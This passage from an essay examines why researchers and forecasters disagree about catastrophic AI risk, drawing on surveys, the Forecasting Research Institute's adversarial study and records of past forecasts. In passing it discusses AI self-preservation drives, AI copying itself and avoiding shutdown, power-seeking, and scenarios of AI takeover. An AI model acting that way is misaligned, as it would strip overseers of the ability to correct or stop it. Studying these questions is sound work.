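|---|---|---|---|
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

Safety researchers in the survey had more faith in existing methods and were much more worried, as Manheim would expect. But all their averages are multiples of one seventh, so they probably come from only seven people. Most of the safety researchers had taken part in the same fellowship programme.

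Across the whole sample, Field found two clusters of beliefs. One treats AI as a controllable tool that people can switch off and whose dangers are exaggerated. The other treats it as an agent that may develop drives of its own. Field drew these clusters from the five statements with the strongest correlations, which do not include the statement that existing methods could produce AGI. Only 27% of respondents agreed with that statement, while 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. At least half of the sample therefore agreed with the second statement but not the first.

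A larger survey also found doubt about existing methods. In 2025, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) reported that 76% of its respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Both surveys are an imperfect test of Manheim's claim, because they predate the mathematical results of 2026 and neither included a question about whether current models reason. They do show that many experts worry about catastrophe without expecting it to come from today's methods.

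### Eight weeks of argument

The most careful study of why people disagree about the risk itself took place in April and May 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge predictions, recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried participants were all experts in the field, while the sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. Over eight weeks they read, debated online and in video calls, and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would most change their forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

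At the start of the debate, the median worried participant gave a 25% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.1%. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Little of this small change came from the debate itself. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates did so because of the attention that AI risk had begun to receive from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

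One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Institute calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

This figure is easier to interpret with one of the Institute's examples. A worried participant puts the risk at 25% and gives a crux a 20% chance of coming true. If it does, the participant's estimate will fall to 6.2%. If not, it will rise to 29.7%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is still 25%:

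0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

Even when the answer to a question could change someone's estimate a great deal, they should expect no change on average, because their current estimate already allows for both answers. The two sides can expect the gap between them to shrink only if they disagree about how likely each answer is. Evidence by 2030 could still be useful, since an unexpected answer could move one side a long way.

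The two groups also differed on what evidence would change their minds. The worried participants' best cruxes were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Progress in many commonly debated abilities was not a strong crux for either group, so a new reasoning test probably would not have been one either.

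Both groups expected AI to become very capable. The sceptics gave a median chance of 90% that AI would surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. This counts against Manheim's claim, at least for forecasts that run to 2100. The groups disagreed about how soon AI would go far beyond human abilities, whether it would have dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The worried group's median forecast for when AI would replace humanity as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

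Whether someone believes LLMs can reason could affect the first of these disagreements, because a lasting weakness in current designs would delay superhuman AI. It has much less to do with the other three. The participants also made their forecasts more than a year before OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, so repeating the study might produce different cruxes.

The groups largely agreed about the risk over the next thousand years. The worried participants estimated a 40% chance, and the sceptics a 30% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being. Some sceptics regarded even a 1% risk as high. One wrote that policies should be the same whether the chance of losing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%.

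### What larger groups predict

Surveys show that AI researchers disagree widely about the risk of extinction. The largest, by the research group AI Impacts, found a median estimate of about 5% for extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction, a figure cited in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*. Field reports that roughly 40% of the respondents put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. People may share that policy preference even if they disagree about the probability of disaster.

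The best current source for AGI dates is the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers from April and May. It defines AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

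People often quote 2050 as the year when experts expect AGI, but that date applies only if AGI arrives this century. Together, the median figures imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The question was also about what the panel would agree on, which is not quite the same as whether AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected an earlier report after a critic pointed out a similar confusion.

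The medians hide large differences within the panel. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the most optimistic quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while the least optimistic quarter gave 30%. There are seven of these famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Claude has since helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, but neither forecast is strong evidence about whether AI will seek power or whether people can stop it.

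### How past forecasts turned out

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened. His forecasts had been more optimistic about progress than most.

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
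| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

The last forecast comes from a newer round of the AI Impacts survey, in December 2024. Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. But Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on employment or the size of the economy by now.

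The most aggressive forecasters, by contrast, overestimated the pace of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared their scenario with events and found that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the speed they predicted. In July they raised the estimate to about 75%. Even so, those who expected rapid progress were closer on mathematics and programming.

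In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people forecast questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and the Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall. This doesn't contradict Todd, whose comparison covers only AI and a later period.

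Poor forecasts of capability are a reason to distrust anyone who is confident that superhuman AI is far off. They are a weaker reason to doubt low estimates of existential risk. The sceptics in the adversarial study already expected very capable AI, and their low estimates depended mainly on what they thought would happen after it arrived. There is no comparable record of past forecasts about losing control to AI, because nearly all of them are still unresolved.

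### Different kinds of question and evidence

Researchers disagree partly because they are trying to do different things. Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude got from Dallas to Texas to Austin in order to explain a mechanism, while AISI measured an outcome, how often GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated network. Even a perfect record of break-ins would not show how the model planned them, and nobody could predict that record from a full account of Claude's steps. Field relates this difference to the researcher Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between an "engineering approach", which starts from problems in existing systems, and a "philosophy approach", which starts from the limits of very advanced ones and allows thought experiments that no current system could act out. Field's data fit this distinction only loosely. Safety researchers knew more about safety concepts and slightly less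 about technical ones such as Markov random fields, but he did not measure which approach they used in their work.

Researchers also choose between studying failures and studying the best performance. Marcus finds it embarrassing that Claude could not solve the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs in 2025. He accepts that many people fail too, but expects more of a machine with gigabytes of memory. Todd looks instead at the highest score that any model has reached on FrontierMath. Failures matter most to someone deciding whether to trust a model with a power station, but one success may be enough to concern someone worried about an attack on it. Queen and Zou found that many well-known reports of failures had gone out of date, but their study doesn't show whether such reports made anyone more sceptical about existential risk.

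Researchers can study only the models they have access to. Jia and Mu used small models whose weights anyone can download, including Gemma 2 9B, to study how planted errors affect a model's internal vectors. AISI could test OpenAI's strongest systems with their safeguards off. Researchers who need to look inside a network will therefore often study weaker models than researchers who test for danger. It is only a guess that this difference leads the two groups to different opinions about AI in general.

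### The burden of proof and the cost of error

The adversarial study provides direct, if limited, evidence that people start from different assumptions. The sceptics in the study tended to assume that the world changes slowly, so they required strong evidence for a rapid extinction. The worried participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of others, as the arrival of humans did for large mammals on most continents. They therefore thought that anyone who expected people to remain safe had to explain why. They also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics distrusted as a way to predict the future.

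Marcus writes that even if machines were superintelligent and wanted to take over, those who predict extinction would have to explain how this would lead to the death of every human being, and that he has never seen a good explanation. This objection would stand even if LLMs reasoned perfectly, so his low estimate of extinction risk does not depend only on his view of their reasoning. One can reply that a weak chess player cannot predict which moves will beat her, only that a much stronger player will probably win. But this reply depends on the world resembling chess, where both sides start with equal pieces. At the start of a conflict with AI, people would control the factories, armies and power supplies.

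People may also agree on the probability and disagree about what to do. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a catastrophe with a loss of L and a probability of p, it is worth taking when

p × L > C

If the loss from the catastrophe would be a thousand times the loss from taking the precaution, the precaution is worth taking at any probability above 0.1%. By this rule, even the median sceptic in the adversarial study, who put the probability at 0.12%, should support it. If the loss from the catastrophe would be only a hundred times as large, the threshold rises to 1%, and the precaution would be worth taking on the worried group's estimates but not on the sceptics'.

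Marcus thinks that false alarms do harm that such calculations leave out. He argues that every warning of extinction leads investors to put more money into OpenAI and Anthropic, which concentrates power in companies he considers dangerous. He gives no measurements showing that warnings caused the investment, and Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is a better explanation for it. Even if he is right, the harm from false alarms does not make extinction less likely.

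### Training, employers and funding

Field asked respondents how well they knew four ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, which 63% had never heard of or knew only by name. People who knew it better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research rather than disagreement with it.

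The correlation is real but weak, and its square shows that familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Causation may also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. When Field gave respondents short texts to read, three of them about the dangers of AI or other technologies, their opinions hardly changed. The adversarial study is stronger evidence against his suggestion. Its sceptics read and debated for a median of 80 hours and could summarise the other side's arguments well, yet their median estimate rose by only 0.02 percentage points.

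Employers might influence opinion too. In Field's survey, people in industry were slightly more likely than academics to call the risks overstated, but the industry averages seem to come from only 14 people. But 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes a real risk that AI will advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. We can't infer from the number of signatures what share of employees agree.

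Self-interest is not much use as an explanation of what AI company employees say about the danger without evidence of what a particular person would have said in a different job. It could lead them to play down the danger to protect their jobs, or to emphasise it to advertise how powerful their products are. Marcus, a critic of these companies, thinks that at least some people who work there sincerely believe the warnings.

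Funding might also explain the disagreement. Open Philanthropy paid for the adversarial study, and its staff helped choose the worried participants. The fellowship that funded Field's survey also supplied most of the safety researchers in it. These connections could have affected who took part, which is a reason not to treat either sample as representative. Neither study tested whether money changes what researchers conclude, so this explanation remains conjecture.
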